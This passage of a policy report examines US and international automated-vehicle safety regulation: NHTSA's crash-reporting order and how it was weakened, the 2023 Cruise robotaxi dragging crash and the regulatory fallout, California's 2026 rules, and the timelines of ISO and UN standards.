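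Without a standard, it is also hard to tell whether a recall has succeeded. NHTSA had no agreed limit on how long a car could take to detect an inattentive driver, so it had to judge Tesla's remedy by looking for further crashes and comparing the software before and after the recall. It also settled the matter in talks with Tesla, whereas a proposed standard would have gone out for public comment.

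Recalls can also be slow. More than seven and a half years passed between the Williston crash and the Autopilot recall. Recalls tend to require a pattern of crashes, which takes longer to emerge when a manufacturer has few cars on the road.

NHTSA is still proceeding product by product. In September 2026 it opened an investigation of openpilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Even the requirement the NTSB wants might not have covered this case, because H-26-4 applies to new cars with Level 2 systems, and owners install openpilot themselves in cars they already own.

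## Did crashes bring rules on reporting crashes?

On June 29, 2021, NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report crashes of vehicles with an ADS or Level 2 partial automation. The agency did not name any crash as the reason. The growing number of such vehicles, a series of Autopilot crashes and a new administration probably contributed to the decision. The order has stayed in force after another change of government, but in a weaker form.

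### Who has to report, and what

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) applies to companies that make these vehicles or their equipment, including software, and to companies that operate ADS vehicles. It places no duty on ordinary owners. A company must start reporting once NHTSA serves it with the order. Comma.ai is on the list of companies served, so the order also covers systems that owners install themselves.

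A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that this window allows for handovers between car and driver, and for confusion about which of them was driving. The window also prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the system switched off a moment before impact. A crash can count even if the vehicle hit nothing, as long as someone alleges that its steering or braking contributed.

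Companies also can't wait to confirm the facts before reporting, because a news story, customer complaint or lawsuit is enough to start the reporting period. The table shows the reporting deadlines under successive versions of the order.

| Type of crash | From June 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to the hospital | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days, if a vehicle strikes the person |
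| An air bag deploys, with none of the above | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days for an ADS; no report for Level 2 |
| Any other ADS crash with property damage | Following month | Following month | Following month, except for some minor crashes |

NHTSA publishes the reports on its website and updates them monthly. Companies can ask it to withhold three items: the version of the system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. An outsider would often need those items to work out whether the software was at fault. In 2021, a company that failed to report fully or truthfully risked a civil penalty of up to $22,992 per violation per day, capped at about $115 million for a related series of violations.

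### Did a particular crash prompt the order?

NHTSA's stated reasons for the order are general. In the agency's announcement, acting administrator Steven Cliff said the data would "help quickly identify safety issues that could emerge in these automated systems." The order refers to the "rapid evolution of these technologies" and to testing on public roads. NHTSA argues in it that finding defects "does not and should not wait for injuries or deaths to occur." The agency supports this argument with court cases about General Motors vehicles from the 1970s, but cites no crash of an automated vehicle.

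The agency also had a practical reason that didn't depend on any one crash. It learned very little about automation from its existing "early warning" rules, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Manufacturers reported a death only if someone had claimed that a defect caused it. They reported quarterly and didn't have to identify vehicles with an ADS or Level 2 system. Companies that only operated automated vehicles usually didn't have to report at all.

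The order came 73 days after the Tesla crash near Houston, and many people still believed then that nobody had been in the driver's seat. It also came five months after a new president took office. The order made crash reporting compulsory, although less than 16 months earlier, under the previous administration, NHTSA had defended voluntary disclosure as the best way to advance transparency. The change of administration explains that reversal at least as well as the Houston crash does.

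The order's content is better evidence of influence. NHTSA could have limited the order to ADS vehicles, which were new and few, but it also included Level 2 systems and warned that drivers' overreliance on them could amount to a safety defect. The NTSB had found such overreliance in the Williston and Mountain View crashes, so the Autopilot crashes as a group probably widened the order's scope. The order also covers prototypes with a test driver, like Uber's car in Tempe, but this is weaker evidence because SAE's definitions already treated those prototypes as ADS vehicles.

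### Why NHTSA could act quickly

Congress has given NHTSA the power to "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports". The agency doesn't have to publish a proposal and take comments before using this power, although it does before setting a safety standard. It did need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal agencies' requests for information. NHTSA (2021) requested emergency approval on the day it issued the order and received a six-month approval the next day.

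A reporting order also avoids the hardest part of writing a standard. NHTSA can require a company to disclose that its car hit a cyclist without deciding how well the car should have detected cyclists or designing a test for it. The agency has made much slower progress on both tasks. Almost five years after the order, NHTSA (2026) reported to Congress that it was still researching how to test an ADS, including with simulation and track tests that mix real and virtual objects. The new rulemakings in the report dealt with lights, windshield wipers, defrosters and gearshifts in vehicles without manual controls. A separate rule on assessing how safely an ADS drives is on the federal agenda, but OMB's listing says the process would begin by asking the public how to assess this.

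### How the order became weaker

NHTSA can also amend the order without a full rulemaking, so it can loosen the requirements almost as easily as it imposed them. The first amendment, in August 2021, had companies file through an online portal without changing the substance of the requirements, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The second, NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), took effect on May 15, 2023, and was the first to loosen the requirements. It gave companies five days instead of one to report crashes that met only the air-bag or towing criteria. It came under the same president as the original order, less than five months before the Cruise crash.

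The larger revision followed the next change of government. NHTSA signed its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) on April 24, 2025, and it took effect on June 16. The order extended the one-day reporting deadline to five days and ended reports of Level 2 crashes whose only qualifying result was a tow. If a partially automated car runs off the road and needs towing, the crash no longer has to be reported to NHTSA unless an air bag deploys, someone goes to the hospital or a vehicle hits a vulnerable road user.

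The amendment also exempted ADS crashes with no more than $1,000 in expected damage, unless the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck something. This mostly exempts crashes in which another driver bumps a robotaxi. Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, or to repeat another company's report of the same crash.

NHTSA gave practical reasons for these changes. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, yet the agency often took several days to follow up. Duplicate reports added little information and sometimes caused confusion. NHTSA now estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319, although part of the drop comes from better estimates and more experienced staff.

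Those reasons are convincing for the duplicates and the empty monthly reports, but less so for Level 2 tow-aways, because a car that leaves its lane and gets stuck may reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the amendment dropped some useful reporting and did little about companies that underreport.

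The government also had a commercial aim. NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, described the 2025 policies as first steps toward "a more welcoming environment for the next generation of automotive technology", as quoted in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Reuters had reported that one of the president-elect's transition teams wanted to eliminate the crash-reporting program, but Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the amended order kept its basic structure. Sidley also reports that NHTSA published a notice withdrawing AV STEP, the voluntary program proposed in January 2025.

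The current order is set to run until April 2028. In May 2026, after 14 comments, NHTSA decided to leave it unchanged. The agency still needed OMB to renew its approval, because nobody is obliged to answer a federal request for information without a valid approval number. OMB had last approved it on March 6, 2023, for three years. NHTSA opened the renewal to comment two days before that period ended, and by late May it was asking OMB for a "reinstatement".

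A regulation would be harder to undo, since NHTSA would need another rulemaking to weaken it. The agency has been planning such a regulation since before the 2025 amendment. It was then considering whether to cover more kinds of incident and require companies to report fleet sizes and miles driven, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. In May 2026 it was still planning the proposal.

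### What the reports have led to

NHTSA uses the reports mainly to find defects. It says reports on Level 2 systems have informed numerous investigations, and they were one source for the Autopilot investigation that ended in the recall of two million cars.

On May 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a developer testing automated vehicles in Texas, after identifying 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The vehicles had changed lanes into other cars' paths, failed to slow for stopped traffic and hit objects partly blocking the lane. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, one crash caused a minor injury. Avride, which said its crash rate was falling, recalled 223 vehicles that August to update their software.

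Avride is on the order's list, so NHTSA probably learned of at least some of these crashes from the company's reports. The recall came 106 days after the investigation opened, whereas the Autopilot recall took years. Avride's small fleet was much easier to fix, but the case shows that NHTSA can now act on a pattern of crashes before a serious one happens.

The reports have had less effect on standards. The regulation most closely tied to them is a planned rule that would make the reporting requirement permanent. To address mishaps, the administration was also developing requirements in July 2026 for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The crash reports would be an obvious source of evidence for those requirements.

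### What the reports leave out

The order doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles have driven, so the reports can't show which system crashes most often. For example, a company with 40 crashes over 20 million miles would have two crashes per million miles, while a company with 10 crashes over one million miles would have ten. Several commenters wanted more data in 2026, but NHTSA declined to add mileage. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a way to compare technologies, and said it could request mileage during an investigation.

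Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they detect. An ADS usually records a crash in detail and can send the data to its operator. A carmaker that sells Level 2 systems may have to rely on complaints, lawsuits or news stories if its cars don't transmit such data. A company with good detection can appear more dangerous than one that rarely hears about its crashes. NHTSA expects to receive about 3,700 initial reports a year on Level 2 crashes and 5,400 on ADS crashes, but those totals are a poor measure of relative safety, especially because companies must report minor ADS crashes but not minor Level 2 crashes.

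NHTSA refused to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It also turned down requests for independent verification of crash reports, arguing that checks would delay the reports and that it already compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints.

### Cruise's incomplete reports

Cruise left the most important fact about its crash out of the reports this system required. Under the version then in force, the company had to report the crash within a day and send an update within ten days. Both reports described the collision with the pedestrian, but neither mentioned that the taxi had then moved off and dragged her.

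Cruise settled with NHTSA in a consent order on September 30, 2024. It agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and submit a plan for complying with the reporting order. For at least two years, with an optional third, it also had to

- report how many vehicles it was operating, how far they had driven and whether anyone was behind the wheel;
- disclose software changes and violations of traffic law;
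- meet with NHTSA every quarter.

NHTSA thus obtained from Cruise, as part of a settlement, the mileage data it has declined to require from every company.

The criminal case ended on similar terms. On November 14, 2024, the Justice Department announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The company accepted a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company keeps its promises. Cruise had to cooperate with the government, run a safety compliance program and report on it each year.

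These sums were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. NHTSA's penalty equaled the maximum 2021 fine for about 65 days of a single violation. But the order mattered because it required Cruise to give a written account within a day, which prosecutors could later compare with what the company knew.

The case also weakens one of NHTSA's arguments for dropping the one-day deadline. The agency said in 2026 that most companies contact it directly right after learning of an especially noteworthy crash. Cruise spoke to NHTSA the morning after the crash, but its staff didn't point out the dragging.

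## What changed after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023?

A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, and as a result the company lost its permits to run driverless cars in California within about three weeks. The state adopted new rules for automated vehicles almost 31 months after the crash, but its DMV had begun planning them before it. The crash probably influenced some of the rules' wording, and the best evidence is a phrase about making an injury worse.

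### How the crash happened

Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analyzed the technical causes. Cruise filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines and adds safety lessons, which Cruise had not asked either firm to provide. It advises readers to assume that both reports show the company in the best possible light.

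The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. Both set off when the light turned green. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal. The table gives times relative to the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is traveling at about 5.5 mph |
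| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it has sped up to about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software sends steering and braking commands |
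| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 8.8 | It stops again, with a rear wheel on her legs |

Koopman identifies several chances to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The robotaxi sped up while the woman was crossing its lane because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is necessary to protect that person, and Koopman thinks the robotaxi may have broken this law. The software also predicted paths that would bring the woman and the Nissan together, but did not treat this as a possible collision. The robotaxi would have narrowly avoided her if it had braked the instant she landed in its lane. It took about half a second to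 command hard braking, and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

A different error led to the dragging. After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the response depended on who else was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the collision seemed. To locate the impact, the software used its record of where nearby objects had been just before. By then the woman was so close that the car's body hid all of her from its lidar, or laser sensors, except one raised leg bent toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over.

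The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. It might have gone as far as 100 feet, but her trapped body made a wheel slip, and the software responded by gradually stopping the car. A side camera had her legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as a person's.

### Why pulling over caused harm

Cruise programmed the robotaxi to pull over as a way to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE J3016 defines as a stable stop. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this stop doesn't have to carry the lowest possible risk, and that SAE does not present J3016 as a safety standard.

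Pulling over after a minor collision usually makes sense, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or delay an ambulance. But if a person is under the car, any movement is far more dangerous than staying put. The policy of pulling over was therefore safe only if the software correctly detected where everyone was, and a collision makes errors in that detection likely.

The software had braked because something was in the lane ahead, and Cruise had programmed it to assume that an unidentified object there might be a pedestrian. But the software did not apply that assumption when determining whether to move again. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

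If the car had stayed still for a few seconds after the impact, Cruise's remote assistants could have kept it there, which might have prevented the dragging. They connected from Arizona within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. According to notes from a later interview, one of them saw the woman on the hood and heard bumps, although Quinn Emanuel could not confirm this account. A safety driver could also have kept the car still, and Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early.

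### Was the pull-over a response to blocked streets?

In a second paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) suggests why Cruise may have programmed its cars to move so soon. Residents and city officials had complained for months about robotaxis blocking streets, and the immediate pull-over was "possibly" the company's response. This is conjecture, and the published part of Exponent's analysis gives no reason for the design beyond reaching a minimal risk condition.

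Cruise's recall report gives the idea some support. It describes the maneuver as intended to minimize "safety risks and other disruption", so keeping traffic moving was one of its purposes. But it dates the earliest affected software to October 26, 2021. Cruise had begun driverless rides in San Francisco only the month before, and the county's transportation authority sent its letter describing 911 calls about stalled robotaxis in January 2023. The complaints of 2023 can't explain why software from 2021 had the defect, though Cruise may have expected such complaints or made the pull-over quicker once they arrived.

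Even if Koopman is wrong about Cruise's motive, a company that tries to prevent blocked lanes can easily create this kind of danger without noticing. Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. If such collisions happen at random, the chance of at least one in five million miles is

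1 − exp(−5/10) ≈ 39 percent at the higher rate, and 1 − exp(−5/100) ≈ 5 percent at the lower.

Blocked lanes happen much more often, and people complain about them. Engineers who adjust the software to reduce the problems they can see will therefore get good results for millions of miles and probably have no evidence of the added danger until it injures someone.

Cruise updated the software so that the car would have stayed still on October 2, but the change probably means more cars standing in traffic after collisions. Braking involves a similar trade-off. NHTSA investigated Cruise because its cars braked hard when they shouldn't have and other drivers ran into them, and closed the case after a recall in August 2024, as the California State Assembly notes. A developer can prevent such false alarms by requiring stronger evidence of an obstacle before the car brakes, but the car will then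 react later to a real one. Koopman sees the half-second delay in San Francisco as relevant to this trade-off, though there is no evidence that Cruise had delayed braking for that reason.

### The crash and the company's silence

By early morning on October 3, Cruise had told more than 100 employees about the dragging. That day, Cruise staff met the DMV and played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included it. They planned to let the video "speak for itself", so nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. A poor internet connection may have interrupted the footage. The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise supplied the full video on October 13. On October 16, officials accused the company of misleading them, and on October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits.

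The California DMV suspended two of Cruise's permits on the same day, citing both the pull-over that dragged the pedestrian and Cruise's failure to disclose it. The *Order of Suspension* (2023) for the deployment permit, which Cruise needed to charge passengers, states that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" when a pedestrian is involved. In the same order, the DMV accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. A separate *Order of Suspension* (2023) suspended the permit for driverless testing, but Cruise could still test with safety drivers.

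The DMV's conditions for lifting Cruise's suspension suggest that it cared at least as much about the car as about Cruise's failure to share complete information. Of the eight items it asked Cruise for, five concerned the cause of the crash, the changes Cruise had made in response, and its safety procedures, while only two concerned the incomplete disclosure. Cruise's chief legal officer also told a colleague that the DMV's main concern was the car's failure to distinguish a person underneath it from another object. But Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", and Koopman similarly thinks the DMV was arguably reacting more to the feeling that Cruise had duped it than to the crash.

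The DMV would probably have acted over the dragging alone, since it had pulled Pony.ai's permit in 2021 after a much milder crash. Cruise's silence may still have made the penalty harsher. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger, the DMV had accepted only a voluntary 50 percent cut in the company's fleet.

The recall of 950 driverless systems in November 2023 addressed the crash itself, as did a settlement with the injured woman, reportedly worth $8 million to $12 million. The federal penalties over Cruise's crash reports were for its lack of candor. A CPUC order of December 1, 2023, also required Cruise to show why it should not be sanctioned for giving incomplete information and making misleading public statements. Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and to report more data on collisions and minimal risk conditions.

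The leadership changes were also mainly about candor. Chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned and nine executives lost their jobs, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Quinn Emanuel says Cruise removed senior leaders from the legal, regulatory and communications teams that had handled the disclosures. The law firm's recommendations cover crisis management and dealings with regulators, because Cruise had not asked it to assess the safety of the cars.

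Cruise cut 24 percent of its staff in December 2023 and never regained permission to run driverless cars in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024, though it still uses the technology in Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system. The crash and the suspension must have made the decision to end funding more likely by keeping driverless cars off the road. They don't fully explain it, since General Motors kept supporting the business for about a year after the suspension.

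### When California began revising its rules

The DMV suspended Cruise under rules dating from 2018. It had started discussing changes to them well before the crash.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 27, 2023 | First public workshop on new rules |
| July 14, 2023 | Second workshop, on heavy vehicles |
| October 2, 2023 | Cruise crash |
| August 30, 2024 | Informal draft |
| April 25, 2025 | Formal proposal |
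| December 3, 2025, and January 21, 2026 | Revised versions |
| April 28, 2026 | Final approval |

The main purpose of the workshops was to open California's roads to heavy automated trucks, which the state explicitly prohibited while companies tested them in Texas, Arizona and Arkansas. But the January agenda, in California DMV's *Public Workshop* (2023), also lists possible new requirements for light vehicles, covering data reporting, remote operators and the "Minimal Risk Maneuver", which is how a car reaches a safe stop. The crash did not put these topics on the DMV's agenda, because the DMV was already considering them more than eight months before a Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath.

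It is harder to tell whether the crash sped up adoption. The new rules took 20 months from first draft to approval, compared with 26 months for the 2018 rules, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones*. However, more than 13 months passed between the July 2023 workshop on heavy vehicles and the first draft, and the crash could just as easily have lengthened that interval as shortened it. The workshop's agenda, California DMV's *Public Workshop* (2023), describes the rulemaking only as a possibility and sets no target date, so there is no earlier timetable to compare with the actual one.

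### What the new rules require

The table compares the main provisions with the agendas of the two workshops held before the crash. It leaves out the rules on emergency responders, many of which come from a separate 2024 state law.

| Subject | Requirement adopted in 2026 | On the 2023 agendas? |
|---|---|---|
| Test mileage | At least 50,000 miles at each permit stage for most light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones | Yes, as possible thresholds for heavy vehicles |
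| Remote operators | Training, a driver's license and the ability to immobilize the vehicle | Yes |
| Crash reports | Reports to the DMV under every type of permit, in the federal format, even if the federal requirement ends | Yes, for heavy vehicles |
| Minimal risk condition | An explanation of how the system reaches one, and how the vehicle stops if a failure prevents that | Yes, as a general subject |
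| Enforcement | Power to limit a company's fleet, hours, area, speeds or weather conditions, or to require a person in the vehicle | No |
| Requests for information | A duty to answer the DMV's questions about an incident | No |

State officials have linked the enforcement powers to Cruise more directly than any other provision. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, or persuade a company to accept something milder. It can now impose limits and lift them once the company shows it has fixed the problem. In a paper for a June 2026 hearing, the California State Assembly describes these powers as mirroring the voluntary steps taken with Cruise. But its example is the 50 percent fleet cut that Cruise accepted in August 2023 after several crashes and blocked streets. So if Cruise inspired these powers, those earlier incidents explain them better than the dragging,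 after which the DMV used the full suspension it already had the power to impose.

The DMV's own explanation of the new rules is more general. California DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) justifies the new powers by pointing to incidents that "do not require a full suspension of the permit". It traces the rules to the 2023 workshops, two roundtables with first responders and comments on the 2024 draft, without naming a crash. The agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons* bases the requirement to identify every remote operator on industry best practice and the DMV's experience as a regulator. That experience included Cruise and the other companies testing in the state.

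The change that most closely matches the crash is in the wording of the rule on suspending permits. In 2023, the California DMV could suspend a testing permit if a company's conduct created "an unreasonable risk to the public", as quoted in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The new rule refers to an unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The 2025 proposal used the same four terms to describe what a company's safety case must address before deployment.

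The phrase "exacerbating injury" fits the Cruise crash, in which the robotaxi dragged a woman whom another car had already hit. The DMV wrote in its suspension orders that the pull-over increased the risk of "further injury". But the phrase could have another source, because a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance can also make an injury worse. San Francisco's emergency responders had complained dozens of times about blocked roads and disruption at emergency scenes. The phrase is still the best evidence that the crash affected the scope of the rules.

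### Would the new rules have prevented the dragging?

The mileage requirement would have done very little. At the higher of Cruise's two estimated rates, one dangerous collision per 10 million miles, a 50,000-mile test would have about a 0.5 percent chance of including one. Cruise had driven about 100 times the test distance. A minimum mileage can screen out a system that makes frequent mistakes, but not one that fails only in rare situations.

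The rule on remote operators would have helped only a little, because the car began to pull over before anyone had connected to it. An operator who could stop the car might have shortened the dragging by a few seconds.

The requirement to explain the minimal risk condition is more directly relevant, but it may not be strict enough. A company could meet it by describing a policy like Cruise's, in which the car stays still after some collisions and pulls over after others. Whether that would satisfy the DMV depends on how closely officials question the description. The additional explanation of how a vehicle stops safely concerns system failures, but Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault in the Cruise car, which behaved as Cruise had designed it to.

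The 2025 proposal gave companies 10 business days to provide substantive information in response to questions about an incident, and let the DMV suspend or restrict the permit of a company that didn't. Cruise would have met that deadline, since it handed over the full video eight business days after its first meeting with the DMV. The new procedure might still have helped the DMV get past Cruise's silence, because it could have asked for preliminary information in writing instead of relying on a video call.

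The new reporting rules could add to the pressure that Koopman suspects led to the pull-over. Companies must now report "vehicle immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and needs a person to retrieve or drive it. A car that stays in the lane after hitting someone could count as one, while a car that pulls out of the lane would not. The DMV will have crash reports to explain some of these stops, but a company that wants a low total has a reason to keep its cars moving.

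### What a technical standard could add

California lets companies choose which technical standards to follow. In the 2026 *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV notes that "no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving systems". A company must describe its safety case, including the standards and methods it used. A standard on behavior after a collision could therefore affect cars on California's roads only if companies chose to apply it.

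Koopman's lessons show what such a standard might require. Before a car moves after a collision, he argues, its system should locate every nearby pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone who may be underneath. The car should also wait briefly for remote assistance, even if it blocks traffic. Both recommendations would have applied to the Cruise car whether or not its software had classified the impact correctly.

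A general requirement to consider situations that a design can't handle would be much harder to trace to the crash, because ISO had already published a standard on them, ISO 21448, in 2022. Koopman cites the standard to explain how a system with no broken parts can still be unsafe.

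## Would the standards have been written anyway?

Most international work on automated vehicle safety began before the crashes or had other motives, and there is little sign that the crashes sped it up. On March 16, 2018, two days before the death in Tempe, government delegates finished a week of meetings in Geneva at WP.29, the UN forum that negotiates vehicle regulations. They had already discussed a framework regulation for Levels 3 to 5, a data recorder for automated driving and a new working party on automated vehicles.

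### Seven projects

| Document | What it covers | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, second edition | Hazards from malfunctioning electronics in production vehicles | First edition 2011; second edition December 2018; project for the next edition October 2024 |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise although nothing has broken | Public specification January 2019; full standard June 2022; decision to revise October 2025 |
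| ISO/TR 4804, later ISO/TS 5083 | How to design an ADS for safety and check the result | Industry paper July 2019; technical report December 2020; technical specification April 2025 |
| IEEE 2846 | Assumptions an ADS should make about other road users | First meeting January 2020; publication April 2022; amendment 2025 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Public specification December 2024 |
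| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 lane keeping on highways | Expert group February 2015; adoption June 2020; in force January 2021; extension June 2022 |
| UN regulation on ADS | Approval of vehicles with an ADS | Framework proposal March 2018; WP.29 vote June 2026; objection period ends January 2027 |

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers malfunctions, such as a sensor that stops working, but not how well a system performs when nothing is wrong with it. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers that subject, including systems whose specification or performance is inadequate and misuse that a designer could reasonably foresee.

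ISO 21448 fits the Tempe crash better than any other document in the table, because Uber's software had no broken parts and still failed to predict where the woman was going. The first version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), was a 54-page specification published 297 days after the crash. An international committee would have had trouble writing and approving it from scratch in that time. When ISO later turned it into a full standard, it took 526 days to get from the start of voting on the draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), to publication.

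The second edition of ISO 26262 is even less likely to have been a response to the Tempe crash. ISO published this full, multi-part standard only nine months after the crash. If it moved at the pace of ISO 21448, voting on the draft began around July 2017, before the crash.

Eleven companies, including BMW, Intel and Volkswagen, published the paper *Safety First for Automated Driving* in July 2019, 16 months after the crash, so the crash could have prompted it. But the companies were also preparing to sell automated vehicles and had a commercial interest in agreeing on what counted as safe. ISO published a version of the paper as a technical report, which only gives information, and later replaced it with a technical specification, which can set requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 followed the Cruise crash by 14 months, but carmakers' growing use of machine learning is enough to explain why it was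 written.

### What the United Nations had already started

UN Regulation 157 goes back to February 2015, more than a year before the Williston crash. That month, Germany proposed an expert group on automated steering, according to *Proposal to establish an informal working group on Automatically Commanded Steering Function*, a page in GlobalAutoRegs' online archive of UN papers on vehicle rules. In 2017, WP.29 asked its committee on brakes and steering to take on Level 3 and 4 automation, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

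The committee was already in a hurry before the Tempe crash. In February 2018, it made Level 3 or 4 lane keeping its first priority, noted the expert group's "ambitious deadline" and recommended task forces that would meet online to make progress before April, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Status report of the ACSF informal group* (2018). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for revised ToR and RoP of the IWG on ACSF* (2018), the group asked that September to write a separate regulation because the work had outgrown the existing steering regulation. WP.29 adopted Regulation 157 in June 2020.

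The UN regulation on ADS also partly originated in the days before the crash. On March 15, 2018, the European Union and Japan submitted a paper with seven priorities for automated driving. The discussion in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for new priorities under WP.29 and 1998 Agreement* (2018) describes a framework regulation that would work both in countries with type approval and in those where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

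It is harder to rule out an effect on GRVA, the working party that later wrote the regulation. In February 2018, WP.29's parent committee asked it to consider creating such a group, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *List of main decisions taken during the 80th (February 2018) session*. WP.29 created the group in June, at its first session after the crash. The American delegate objected that the decision came too quickly and rested on an informal document, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Vehicles* (2018) shows. The crash may have helped persuade the other delegates to act at once, but WP.29 meets only three times a year, and June was its next chance to decide.

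The regulation took another eight years, including two of intensive drafting, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It requires an automated driving system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and a safety case, and must report serious incidents once their vehicles are in use. The rules rely more on these duties than on pass-fail tests, according to WP.29's minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

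In June 2026 WP.29 adopted the rules in two forms. One is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, and each country can write it into its own law. The other is a UN regulation under the 1958 agreement, and it is not yet in force. United Nations (2026), a treaty notice dated July 30, gives governments six months to object. The regulation takes effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News (2026) had reported that the rules were expected to enter into force about a month after the vote.

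### Did the work speed up?

If crashes hurried committees along, the intervals between stages should be shorter after a crash than before it.

| Interval | Length | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, first to second edition | About 7 years | Almost all before Tempe |
| UN Regulation 157, expert group to adoption | 5 years 4 months | Spans Tempe |
| IEEE 2846, first meeting to publication | 2 years 3 months | Between Tempe and Cruise |
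| ISO 21448, specification to full standard | 3 years 6 months | Between Tempe and Cruise |
| ISO 21448, full standard to decision to revise | 3 years 3 months | Spans Cruise |
| ISO/TR 4804 to ISO/TS 5083 | 4 years 4 months | Spans Cruise |
| ISO 26262, second edition to project for the next | 5 years 10 months | Spans Cruise |

Most of these intervals measure different things. The fairest comparison is between the two times ISO replaced a provisional document with a fuller one. One replacement began and ended between the crashes and took three and a half years. The other took ten months longer, and the Cruise crash happened partway through it.

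ISO's timetable explains several of the dates. ISO gives a public specification an initial life of three years, so the one from January 2019 was due for replacement or renewal in early 2022. The full standard was due on February 21, 2022, and ISO published it 129 days late. IEEE aimed to publish IEEE 2846 by the end of 2021 (IEEE, 2021) but published it on April 22, 2022, 112 days late (IEEE, 2022). The UN regulation on ADS met the mid-2026 target that officials had announced two years earlier, according to Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*. None of the three was finished early, but these deadlines are a weak test of whether the Tempe crash sped up the work because the committees probably set all of them after it.

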